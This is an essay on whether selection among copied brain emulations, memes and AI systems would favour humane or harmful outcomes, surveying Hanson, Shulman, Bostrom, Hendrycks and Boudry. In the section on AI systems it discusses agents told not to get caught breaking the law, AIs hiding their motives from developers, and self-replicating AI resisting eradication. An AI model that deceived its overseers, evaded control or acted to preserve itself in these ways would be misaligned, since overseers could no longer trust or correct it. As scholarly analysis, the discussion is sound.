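# Would competition among copied minds and memes favour humane or harmful outcomes?

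## What would it mean for selection to act on copied minds and on memes?

A whole brain emulation is a software model of one particular human brain, faithful enough to behave as that person would. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a model from the scan, which could work even if nobody understood how the brain produces thought. Emulations interest philosophers and economists largely because software is easy to copy. If some minds were copied more than others, they would make up more of the population, and their values, habits and beliefs would become more common. Biologists explain similar processes with the theory of natural selection, and much of the dispute about the long-run future of copied minds is about how far that theory applies to them.

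### Emulations and copying

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom sketches a procedure in which technicians would slice a frozen brain, scan the slices at high resolution, and use image-processing software to build a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. Combining the map with computational models of how these parts work would produce a program that a powerful enough computer could run. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) took the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) to suggest that this might be feasible by mid-century. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) sort current research into neural dynamics (recording what brains do), connectomics (reconstructing their wiring)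 and computational neuroscience. Most writers on selection among emulations assume that the engineering works and ask what happens next.

A copy of an emulation would start as an adult with the original's skills, memories and relationships, whereas a human child inherits a new mixture of its parents' genes, has everything to learn, and takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom points out that because such copies need no time to mature, a population of emulations could double in days or less, as long as there was hardware to run them on and enough earnings to pay for it. Paying for it would become harder as copies multiplied and wages fell.

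The original and the copy are identical at the moment of copying and drift apart afterwards. Suppose an emulated lawyer copies herself on Monday morning. Both lawyers remember the same Sunday, but by Friday they have had different experiences, and after twenty years they may disagree about a lot. Shulman describes how someone could also store an emulation's exact state and start fresh copies from it at any later time, each with the motives and loyalties the emulation had when it was saved. Animal reproduction has no counterpart to this. All the copies that descend from one original mind, or from one saved state, make up a lineage.

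### Memes

In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission or imitation, such as a tune, a catch-phrase, a clothes fashion or a way of making pots. He argued that anything that makes copies of itself, not only a gene, can undergo Darwinian evolution, provided certain other conditions hold. A tune makes copies of itself when it passes from singer to singer. Dawkins cites P. F. Jenkins, who found that male saddlebacks on an island off New Zealand shared about nine songs. Young males learned songs from their neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. Occasionally a bird got a song wrong, and other birds learned the new version.

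Memes compete chiefly for people's time, because a brain can do only one or a few things at once. Dawkins listed three qualities that help a replicator: longevity, fecundity (how many copies it produces) and copying-fidelity. He admitted he was on "shaky ground" with fidelity, because people who pass on an idea usually alter it or blend it with others. He responded by defining the meme of Darwin's theory, for example, as whatever all the people who understand the theory hold in common. This makes the copying of memes faithful partly by definition, since anything that changes from one person to the next doesn't count as part of the meme.

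Emulation would give memes a second way to spread. They could still spread through conversation, with the usual distortions, but copying an emulation would also make an exact copy of every belief, slogan and scruple it holds. A belief that persuades hardly anyone could therefore become very common if the minds that hold it are copied for some other reason, such as their skill at accounting. Koene also ties memes to minds in *Embracing competitive developments*. He argues that each person's way of acquiring and using knowledge supports particular memes, so people have more of a stake in the survival of their patterns of mind than in that of their DNA.

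### The conditions for selection

The usual statement of when selection occurs comes from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin drew three principles from Darwin: the members of a population differ from one another (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. The principles apply whether inheritance is genetic or cultural, and they don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

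Fitness here means the average rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment. An experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues, which Lewontin recounts, shows why the environment belongs in the definition. They let RNA molecules replicate in a simple mixture outside any cell, and copying mistakes produced a mutant resistant to a chemical that slows replication. The mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present. Both types doubled every minute without it, but with it the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0.

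All three conditions could hold for emulations, and each could also fail. Copying errors would contribute little variation because, as Bostrom notes, error-correcting codes and repeated checks of each copy against its original could make them negligible. Emulations would still differ because the first ones would derive from different people. They would also go on learning, adopt new ideas from one another, and perhaps install mental modules taken from other minds, with effects that nobody could fully predict. Shulman imagines developers who create variation on purpose, training thousands or millions of copies of one mind by different methods and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Bostrom suspects that only a completely static society that banned individual experimentation could prevent all this variation.

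Inheritance would be stronger than in any animal, because a copy receives what the original learned as well as its innate traits. Copies would also inherit accidental changes. If twenty years of dull work made an emulation callous, every copy taken afterwards would start out callous. Such change, which a mind or lineage did not choose and would not have endorsed, is called value drift. A lineage could keep drift from accumulating by making every copy from the same saved state and deleting each one before it changed much, so that one copy's experiences would not affect the next.

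No mind would multiply more than another if every mind had the same number of copies, whether because a law required it or because nobody wanted any.

### Why replication alone is not enough

Some people regard continued evolution as no easier to escape than gravity. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, quotes Perry Metzger to that effect and disagrees. Things that replicate and compete for limited resources, he argues, need not evolve to any noticeable degree. The useful question is how much selection there is, and he measures it with Price's equation, which in its simplest form reads:

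change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

A trait spreads to the extent that its bearers multiply faster than those without it. If one creature's sacrifice saves its whole species, the trait behind the sacrifice gains no advantage, because creatures without the trait benefit equally.

Firms fail Yudkowsky's test on inheritance. They compete, some go out of business and a few spin off new firms, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely because much of a firm's character comes from a few executives who cannot be copied. If the resemblance has faded by the fourth generation, selection can accumulate only about four generations of change. DNA, by contrast, is copied with roughly one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations, and another gene can then build on it.

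Selection would have little effect on microscopic self-copying machines, mainly because they would vary so little. Their designers could encrypt the building instructions so that a single flipped bit would scramble everything. A fault in assembly might still pass from machine to machine outside the instructions, but Yudkowsky supposes that a helpful one would cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to something like 999.99999, which leaves almost no difference for selection to act on. The machines would also run out of raw material after a small number of generations, and copying would then nearly stop.

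Yudkowsky's list of conditions is longer than Lewontin's. It includes substantial variation in traits and in reproduction, a persistent correlation between the two, faithful inheritance over long periods, frequent births, and many repetitions. Lewontin called his three conditions necessary and sufficient, in a 1985 wording that *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces. I think the lists are compatible on most readings, but only because Lewontin's covers when a population changes at all, while Yudkowsky's covers when enough change accumulates to build complex new adaptations.

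Emulations fall between Yudkowsky's two cases. They could be copied as exactly as the encrypted machines, which would leave selection few new variants to act on. But the founders would differ as much as the people they came from, and copies would preserve those differences far better than spin-offs preserve a firm's character. Copying could also continue once the hardware was full, since deleting one emulation frees room for another. Selection would then have little chance to build new mental faculties out of random errors, but ample opportunity to favour some existing minds over others. A reader made much the same point in reply to Yudkowsky, saying that a single device that had lost its off-switch could vastly outnumber the others after one step of selection, with no new complexity. Bostrom applies this to people, arguing that if a few members of the original population would gladly make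 as many copies of themselves as they could, protecting everyone else's values from error would not restrain those few.

This kind of sorting acts on whole minds, so a trait can spread even if it had nothing to do with why the mind was copied. If the mind with the most copies happens to be kind or cruel, that trait spreads with it. Price's equation includes the covariance between a trait and the number of copies, whatever its cause.

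### The replicator equation

When the trait in Price's equation is simply membership of a given type, the result is a version of the replicator equation, the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, give its standard form:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of all types, weighted by share. A type with above-average fitness gains share, and gains it faster the further its fitness is above the average. A type with below-average fitness loses share, even if its numbers are rising.

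When copying happens in discrete steps, a lineage's new share is its old share multiplied by fᵢ/f̄. Suppose a lineage makes up 1% of a population and multiplies 10% faster per step than everyone else. Its ratio to the rest of the population starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each step. The ratio reaches 1 to 1 when 1.1ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 steps.

| Steps | Share of the population |
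|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

With human generations of 25 years, 48 steps take 1,200 years. With one round of copying a day, they take seven weeks.

The equation leaves out luck, which matters most for rare types. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a new mutation with a 3% advantage ever takes over at only about 6%. The equation also doesn't allow new types to appear or extinct ones to return, whereas an archived emulation could be restored from storage long after its last running copy had gone.

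Fitness may depend on who else is in the population. In Maynard Smith and Price's Hawk–Dove game, introduced in 1973, two animals contest a benefit b. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight for an expected payoff of (b − c)/2 each, where c, the harm from fighting, exceeds b. Hawks do well among Doves and badly among Hawks, so the population settles at a mixture in which the share of Hawks is b/c. If the harm from fighting is four times the value of the prize, a quarter of the population are Hawks.

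Tarnita and Traulsen object to the field's usual assumption that the game accounts for all differences in reproduction. Types may also grow at different rates when left alone, and in a population of limited size this can reverse the prediction. In one of their examples, a cooperative type dies out if both types have the same growth rate when alone, but survives alongside its exploiters if its rate is 50% higher than theirs. An emulation lineage that loses most of its bargains might likewise persist because it is cheap to run.

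### Levels of selection

The "type" in the equation need not be a type of mind. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which pass on their structure in copies, from interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes interactors as entities that interact with their environment as cohesive wholes, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A mind's saved state would be a replicator, and the running copy that does the work would be an interactor. Memes replicate too, and a whole lineage, or a firm or country made up of several lineages, can win or lose as a unit. Selection could therefore act on memes, single copies, lineages and groups of lineages.

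Selection can push in different directions at once. Lewontin gives the example of certain gene variants in house mice. These variants spread because they get into more than their fair share of a carrier's successful sperm, but mice with two copies of such a variant die or are sterile, which limits its spread. A small population goes extinct if every mouse in it carries two copies of a sterility variant.

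Selection on memes and selection on the people who carry them can align or conflict. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women bear nine children on average, so their creed increases the number of people who carry it. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement choose not to have children, so their idea can last only if other people's children adopt it. Similar conflicts could arise among emulations. A copy that hid to avoid deletion would prolong its own existence but harm its lineage. A state that encouraged leisure might please every lineage within it and still be outcompeted by harder-working states.

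Nobody has measured how strong any of these pressures would be. Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists had too much theory about selection above and below the level of the individual and almost no direct verification of it. There is also no population of emulations to observe.

### Fitness and goodness

A humane outcome here means a future whose minds have lives worth living and treat others decently, including those who cannot repay them. A harmful outcome is a future of widespread suffering, of minds without experience or enjoyment, or of resources destroyed in conflict. Many futures would mix the two. Bostrom also distinguishes two ways a good type of mind could lose out. It might die out, or it might keep its numbers while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. He counts the second as a disaster too, because of what the lost resources could have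 supported.

Humane and harmful outcomes are defined independently of fitness. Bostrom observes that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but this would not be a good thing. Fitness and good outcomes can also coincide. In the Hawk–Dove game, selection keeps most animals peaceful when fighting is damaging enough, though no animal in the model cares about peace. Whether the two coincide for a given trait is a factual question that depends on what the environment favours.

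Bostrom gives two reasons to distrust what he calls the Panglossian view, which is optimistic because evolution has led from simple replicators to creatures with minds, and more recently to longer lives and greater wealth. The first is that observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced observers, so they would see an encouraging record even if life had failed early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. The second is that even a reliable past trend may have depended on conditions that copying minds would remove, such as slow reproduction.

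Social arrangements such as laws, institutions and other people's attitudes are also part of the environment. They help determine which types multiply, and some writers hope to use them to slow or steer selection. For an emulation, the most immediate arrangement would be the one that determines who may copy it.

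## Which minds would be copied most, and who would choose them?

If no law settled who may copy an emulation, whoever could pay for the hardware would choose which ones to copy. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) applies ordinary labour economics to that situation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" is short for emulation. He expects most jobs to go to copies of a few capable people who are willing to live on very little.

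### How copying would lower wages

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to pay for a copy, who would get none of the lawyer's possessions and would have to find her own job. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which she judges by whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. When wages are well above that minimum, the investor can lend the copy the price of her hardware instead of giving it to her, and she can repay him from her earnings.

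Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage slightly, and the lawyer keeps agreeing to copies until the wage reaches her minimum. Hanson argues that even if most lawyers found the idea repellent, the wage would fall to nearly the lowest that any one willing and capable lawyer accepted, as long as the willing ones were too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. There would then be more lawyers than before, but many of those who had been working before would have lost their work, and a large fraction of the total would be copies of one person.

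Some invented numbers show how small an advantage could decide which person that is. Suppose any lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run and clients pay by the contract. A copy of Ada drafts 100 contracts a year and a copy of Ben drafts 105. As competition pushes down the price of a contract, each copy has this much left over after paying for its hardware:

| Price per contract | Surplus per copy of Ada | Surplus per copy of Ben |
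|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $90,000 | $95,000 |
| $200 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| $110 | $1,000 | $1,550 |
| $100 | $0 | $500 |
| $95.24 | −$476 | $0 |

At $1,000 a contract, both lineages do very well, and Ben's surplus is less than 6% larger than Ada's. At $110 it is 55% larger, so if both lineages spend their surplus on new copies, his grows 55% faster. Once there are enough copies of Ben to bring the price down to $95.24, he breaks even and every copy of Ada loses money, even if nobody dislikes her.

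Now suppose Ben refuses to let any copy of himself live on less than $20,000 a year, while Ada will accept $10,000. Ben stops making copies when the price per contract falls to about $190, but Ada continues until it falls to $100. Ben would have to draft 200 contracts a year to earn his minimum at that price, so his extra speed falls far short of making up for his higher minimum.

Few people today whose emulations would be productive would work for bare subsistence, and Hanson accepts that copying would stop early if values stayed as they are. But the few who would accept subsistence would be copied most. Copying could then continue to a subsistence equilibrium, where a mind earns just enough to cover the cost of running it. With any less income, its productivity would fall so much that it could no longer cover that cost.

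Hanson mentions some complications. Whoever paid to train a lawyer would want to recover the investment by charging more than the running cost, as software companies do, and a lineage might limit its numbers to keep its price up. In creative trades, a million workers who think alike may be worth less than a varied group, so different lineages could win different trades. But if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an emulation, or if the first emulations ran fast enough to gain a long lead in experience, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

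The whole argument assumes that emulations arrive before AI that can do the same work more cheaply. In his talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson reports that veteran AI researchers typically thought their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years, which would leave two to four centuries to go. AI has since advanced much faster, which makes the assumption look weaker. In a January 2026 post about worlds with many competing AIs, Beren Millidge says he thinks AI systems are more likely than emulations to fill the role Hanson describes, but that the difference eventually stops mattering. AI systems might also copy themselves up to the limit of the available energy.

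### The traits Hanson expects to spread

Willingness to be copied would matter first. As wages dropped, most new copies would come from capable people who value life even when it is hard, and Hanson expects the values of the most extreme of them to become typical quite soon. After that, typical values could change only as fast as individuals' values drift with age or adjust to harsh circumstances. Investors would speed up the process because they want borrowers who repay, and people who need little and adapt easily have the most left over for repayments.

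Money buys copies directly, so over many rounds of copying Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the greatest long-term return on its investments, whether in copies, skills or leisure. A lineage that is reluctant to copy itself ends up with a small share of the population and wealth. One that copies itself excessively because it likes the company becomes numerous for a while, then loses out too. He therefore expects emulations to keep the comforts that pay for themselves and drop the rest, rather than become as poor as possible.

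Attitudes to death would also change. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of earning a fortune and a large chance of running out of money and losing its hardware. Many people would refuse to make the copy because they would see the likely outcome as a death. Others would see it as losing only the experience since the last copy, which they would think not much worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. The second group could take profitable gambles that the first would refuse.

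In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He expects some selection for people who accept such bargains peacefully, though much less than it would take to produce devotion to a group. He thinks the desire for children would be among the hardest values to change and also among the least profitable, because raising a child would cost far more than copying an adult.

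### Why people don't already live like this

Humans could multiply until they were all poor, but at present they don't. Bostrom says we are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our evolved dispositions no longer maximise the number of our descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men do. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong instinctive aversion to birth control.

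Because human generations are long, a stronger desire to multiply won't spread through the population soon. Slow reproduction also lets the economy grow faster than the population, so average income can rise. Fast copying of minds would end this, and the minds most eager to multiply would soon outnumber the rest.

Settling other planets would not solve the problem. Bostrom notes that a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially. The volume of the sphere it has reached grows with the cube of time, whereas unchecked copying increases the population exponentially. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of expansion, the volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Slower copying only postpones the difficulty. If the population doubled once a century, it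 would grow 1,024-fold between years 1,000 and 2,000, while the volume would still grow only eightfold.

So if nothing limits copying, the resources available per mind must eventually shrink, whatever the minds are like. A government that promised every new copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. The limit could come from a law or from poverty, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

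### Hughes's objections

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's essay in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and the two argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson and Hughes (2007) published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes saw the scenario as a radical Social Darwinism that would eliminate any emulation likely to ask for a minimum wage or join a union. Hanson replied that he was forecasting, and that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest to analyse.

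Hughes's better argument is that laws help to decide which workers prosper. Employers already like staff who work long hours, stay loyal and never organise, but societies have passed laws against serfdom and company towns. He suggested limiting everyone to 50 hours' work a week, banning drugs and chips that induce loyalty, and requiring emulations to keep at least 30% of their processing time for themselves. He would also restrict copying. In his view only existing people have rights, so not making a copy wrongs nobody. Hanson leans towards counting the creation of a life worth living as a good, so by his reasoning a rule that prevented vast numbers of such lives would prevent a great deal of good.

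Hanson also doubted that anyone could enforce such rules. If an emulation's hardware costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100, a man who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers would legally have to pay $1,000,000 a year. He could instead run 10,000 hidden copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies would presumably not report him. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer in every country that could run an emulation efficiently. Hughes agreed that global governance would be needed, and he hoped that automatic monitoring would make enforcement cheap, much as cameras can catch speeding drivers without police at the roadside.

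Hanson and Hughes disagree less about the mechanism than the tone of their exchange suggests, since neither expects wages to stay high if minds can be copied freely. They disagree about whether preventing free copying is worth the surveillance it would require and the lives that would never be lived. Hughes also wanted to redistribute wealth from rich to poor. Hanson asked him who the poor would be, since a million poor copies of one mind might together own more than any human. Hughes admitted that he had no good answer, and suggested a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies.

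Hanson pointed out that conservatives would also have complaints. There might be almost no children. There might also be far more men than women, because he thinks the most-copied minds would come from the extremes of achievement, which men now dominate. If he is right, the sex ratio would shift even if no buyer preferred one sex over the other.

In an invited comment, the science fiction writer David Brin compared Hanson's emulations to plankton, which produce huge numbers of offspring in a simple environment. He suggested that computer owners could make the digital world more complex and a little dangerous, so that investing heavily in a few offspring would work better than producing many. He did not explain why owners who compete on price would bear the expense.

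### Breeding and natural selection

In Hanson's example, the lawyer decides whether to have a copy, and an investor supplies the money. If the law treated emulations as property, their owners would decide. Thieves might also decide. Hanson warns that if pirates stole one copy of an emulation, millions of its copies could end up enslaved in hidden places. That lineage would be very successful by the replicator equation, although its members never wanted to multiply.

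Biologists commonly call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) makes the distinction between domesticated and wild populations central to its account of how artificial minds might develop. Breeding satisfies Lewontin's three conditions, as selection in the wild does, but its results depend on what the breeders want. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Other people bred dogs to fight, so domesticated animals are not always safe.

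Owners breed emulations by choosing which ones to run, and customers contribute when they keep asking for the same pleasant accountant. The obvious qualities to breed for are usefulness and docility. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that artificial minds might be much like slaves and that selection might make them enjoy it. One commenter thought it far-fetched that employers would look for people eager to give up everything they earned, because workers near subsistence have almost nothing to give up. Employers would need people who agree to have their copies work for low wages, and if many people already agree, little selection is necessary. The comment implies that breeding would alter minds most where the quality employers want is rare.

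Emulations that paid for their own copies would be more like wild animals, since no one would have to approve of them. Any habits that earned enough money for hardware would spread, even dishonest ones. Boudry's 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes a small-scale precedent in Tierra, a program in which simple digital organisms copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without human oversight. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites that lived off the parasites. Tierra's organisms were nothing like people, but they show that selection among self-copying programs can favour exploitation that nobody designed.

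### The dispute over AI systems

Writers on AI disagree about which of these two processes describes the development of AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects the most influential AI agents to become selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition among companies and armed forces will let it dominate AI development.

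In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom commit a crime, but it has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so it will generally do better. Rivals then adopt the second design or lose business to it. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. Generations of software could pass in minutes, so the effect would not need centuries to build up.

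Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument shifts between two meanings of "selection". Lewontin's conditions hold for AI systems, but they also hold for cocker spaniels, which people breed for the traits they want. We expect selfishness from blind selection in the wild, whereas developers at present decide which AI systems to build, keep and release, and mostly try to weed out the deceitful and power-hungry ones. Competition doesn't automatically change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

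The disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks applies the word to behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of humans, whether or not it is intentional. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich use the word only for an agent that has its own survival among its unconditional goals. An obedient program that puts a million clerks out of work could therefore be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but perfectly domesticated in theirs. Breeding AIs for docility and usefulness is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it does little to address the fear that helpful ones will displace people.

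In his 2026 essay, Boudry answers a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They make a similar distinction between breeding and selection in open "ecosystems", but he quotes them as saying that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Breeders of cattle and maize select for milk or grain, which has no effect on whether humans stay in control, whereas breeders of AI select for intelligence, which might. When models are freely available, many different users also do the selecting, and some want systems that evade filters or attack computers.

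Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as the history of dogs shows, and that criminals who breed harmful software are pursuing human aims. This is a fair point about who is selecting, but the software would still harm people. His reply about intelligence is weaker. He observes that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But *The Selfish Machine?* itself says that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and his critics worry about systems that have one.

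All of them think that self-copying AI outside human control would be dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures. Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will at some point start to reproduce in the wild, by accident or through malice. Attempts to eradicate them would then favour those hardest to eradicate, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a catastrophe.

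### Breeding minds that understand their breeders

Emulations would be harder to domesticate than the AI systems Boudry and Friederich have in mind. A clever AI might work out what its makers were selecting for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes what it sets out to prove, because an AI would hide its motives only if it were already selfish. That reply fails for emulations, which would be copied from people and so would have the ordinary human wish to go on living. They would also know very well what their owners wanted. If an owner deleted every copy that complained, the others would have good reason to keep quiet, and the owner would be selecting partly for acting ability. Owners could test emulations more thoroughly than any breeder can test dogs, by putting the same saved state through different situations as often as they liked, but nobody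 knows how reliably this would expose a good actor.

Stronger competition would also leave owners less room to indulge their own preferences. Suppose an owner likes Ada because she is kind. When a contract sells for $1,000, choosing her over Ben costs him $5,000 a year per copy, out of a surplus of $95,000. When it sells for $95.24, he loses money on every copy of Ada and can keep choosing her only if he has another source of income. He is still a breeder, but the price now determines most of his decisions. Airlines avoided similar pressure to cut safety partly because passengers had their own lives at stake. A client who buys a contract from Ben has no such stake in how Ben treats other minds.

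## Would copies of one mind sacrifice themselves for one another?

The copies of Ben who drive Ada out of business also compete with one another. If two of them want the last place on a computer, they may fight over it, or one may give way because the other is so like him. Biologists face a similar question about animals that help their relatives to their own detriment, and most start from an answer W. D. Hamilton published in 1964.

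### Hamilton's rule

According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the recipient carries the same gene by common descent. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) gives r as 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones, apart from rare mutations. If an animal loses three offspring by helping, the gene for helping will spread only if a full sibling gains more than six or a clone gains more than three.

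Overall similarity is only a rough guide to r, because what counts is whether the recipient carries the gene for helping. Suppose a mutation makes one cell in a group of clones stop helping. Its relatedness to the others at that gene is now zero, even if they match everywhere else. Howe and colleagues give the example of *Pseudomonas* bacteria in long-lasting lung infections. The bacteria release compounds that gather iron, which their neighbours can also use. Mutants that stop making the compounds save resources, go on using the iron, and spread rapidly.

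### From genes to minds

Two copies of an emulation would not necessarily help each other, even though they would start out more alike than any clones. If a man cares only about his own future, copying him produces two men, each of whom cares only about his own. Hamilton's rule predicts which dispositions will spread, and for emulations the relevant disposition is psychological, such as regarding another copy's projects as one's own.

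Selection could spread that disposition by acting on whole lineages. If copies who give way to one another get more work out of the same hardware than copies who quarrel, their lineage earns more and can pay for more copies. The rough counterpart of relatedness here is the chance that the copy who benefits still has the disposition to help. A copy who has turned selfish after twenty years of dull work is like the *Pseudomonas* mutant. He may share almost everything with the others except the trait that made helping him worthwhile for the lineage.

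A willingness to accept deletion can survive the loss of any number of running copies, as long as one saved state of a mind with that willingness remains.

### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman argues that competition would strongly favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism. Most of his argument is about how much more such a group could produce.

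People work much better when they aren't tired, distracted or bored, and they do no work while asleep. Technicians could regularly save an emulation's state and find the moment when it worked best. For each short job, they could start a copy from that moment, let it finish, then delete it and run a fresh copy on the same hardware. For a longer job, they could let one copy learn the background, save its state again, and start new copies from there to do each part. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. Members of a superorganism would accept this, but emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape.

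The gains from testing training methods on masses of copies could be larger still, because they would accumulate. A lineage whose members accepted deletion could easily delete the failures to free up its hardware. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and an occasional one to improve them. Some methods would work only on the mind they were tested on, so each lineage would benefit most from experimenting on itself. This is disturbing because the lineage would become more productive by creating many damaged minds, whose willingness to take part wouldn't make their lives good.

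A lineage could use the same techniques to make its members trustworthy. It could put copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software directly, and make many more copies from that state once it was sure of their loyalties. Each copy would also consent to regular resets that prevent value drift. Such a group could act together even where no law enforced its agreements. It could also keep to a limit on its numbers, which would raise its wages and help pay for further experiments.

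When wages are at subsistence, minds that refuse deletion may not survive competition with those that accept it. Ben broke even at $95.24 a contract. Suppose another lawyer, Cleo, accepts deletion, and always working from her best hour raises her output to 300 contracts a year on the same $10,000 hardware. Her lineage breaks even at $33.33 a contract. At that price Ben earns $3,500 a year and can't pay for his hardware. The tripling is invented and makes the result dramatic, but Shulman argues that even a modest advantage would be enough to drive Ben out.

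### Who would accept deletion?

Shulman looks for the necessary attitudes among people alive today. He begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, meaning links such as memory between a person's earlier and later selves. Someone who agrees may not greatly mind being deleted if a copy made the night before will carry on.

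Other people may have different reasons. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life's projects. A consequentialist might accept deletion to make room for a mind that would do more good. Even somebody who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to encourage devotion among them. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

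Shulman cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey as evidence that such views are common. The survey asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. More than a third of the academics in its main sample accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Among all 3,226 respondents, 34.5% chose survival and 29.5% chose death (Econlib, 2009).

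The 2020 survey is less encouraging for Shulman. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. They warn against comparing their main results directly with those of 2009, because the new survey covered a much broader group of philosophers and the percentages leave out people unfamiliar with the question. They also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to Shulman's subject. On that question, 27.5% thought the person would survive and 54.2% thought the person would die.

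Neither question is quite the one Shulman needs answered. A traveller who trusts the teletransporter expects someone who remembers her whole life to step out at the other end. When a copy is deleted after an hour's work, nobody will remember that hour, and the remaining copies are more like its siblings than later versions of it. Shulman acknowledges that the survey didn't cover such siblings.

But his argument could still hold if most philosophers, and even most people, disagreed with him, because a few productive people with the right attitudes could supply billions of copies. If scanning were voluntary, the first emulations would also be an unusual group, since people who think that uploading is death would be less likely to sign up.

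### The war example

Governments might ban such practices, but Shulman doubts that a ban in one country would last. If emulation economies doubled in size every few weeks, a country that allowed self-sacrificing copies could soon overpower countries that didn't. It might also be readier to start a war.

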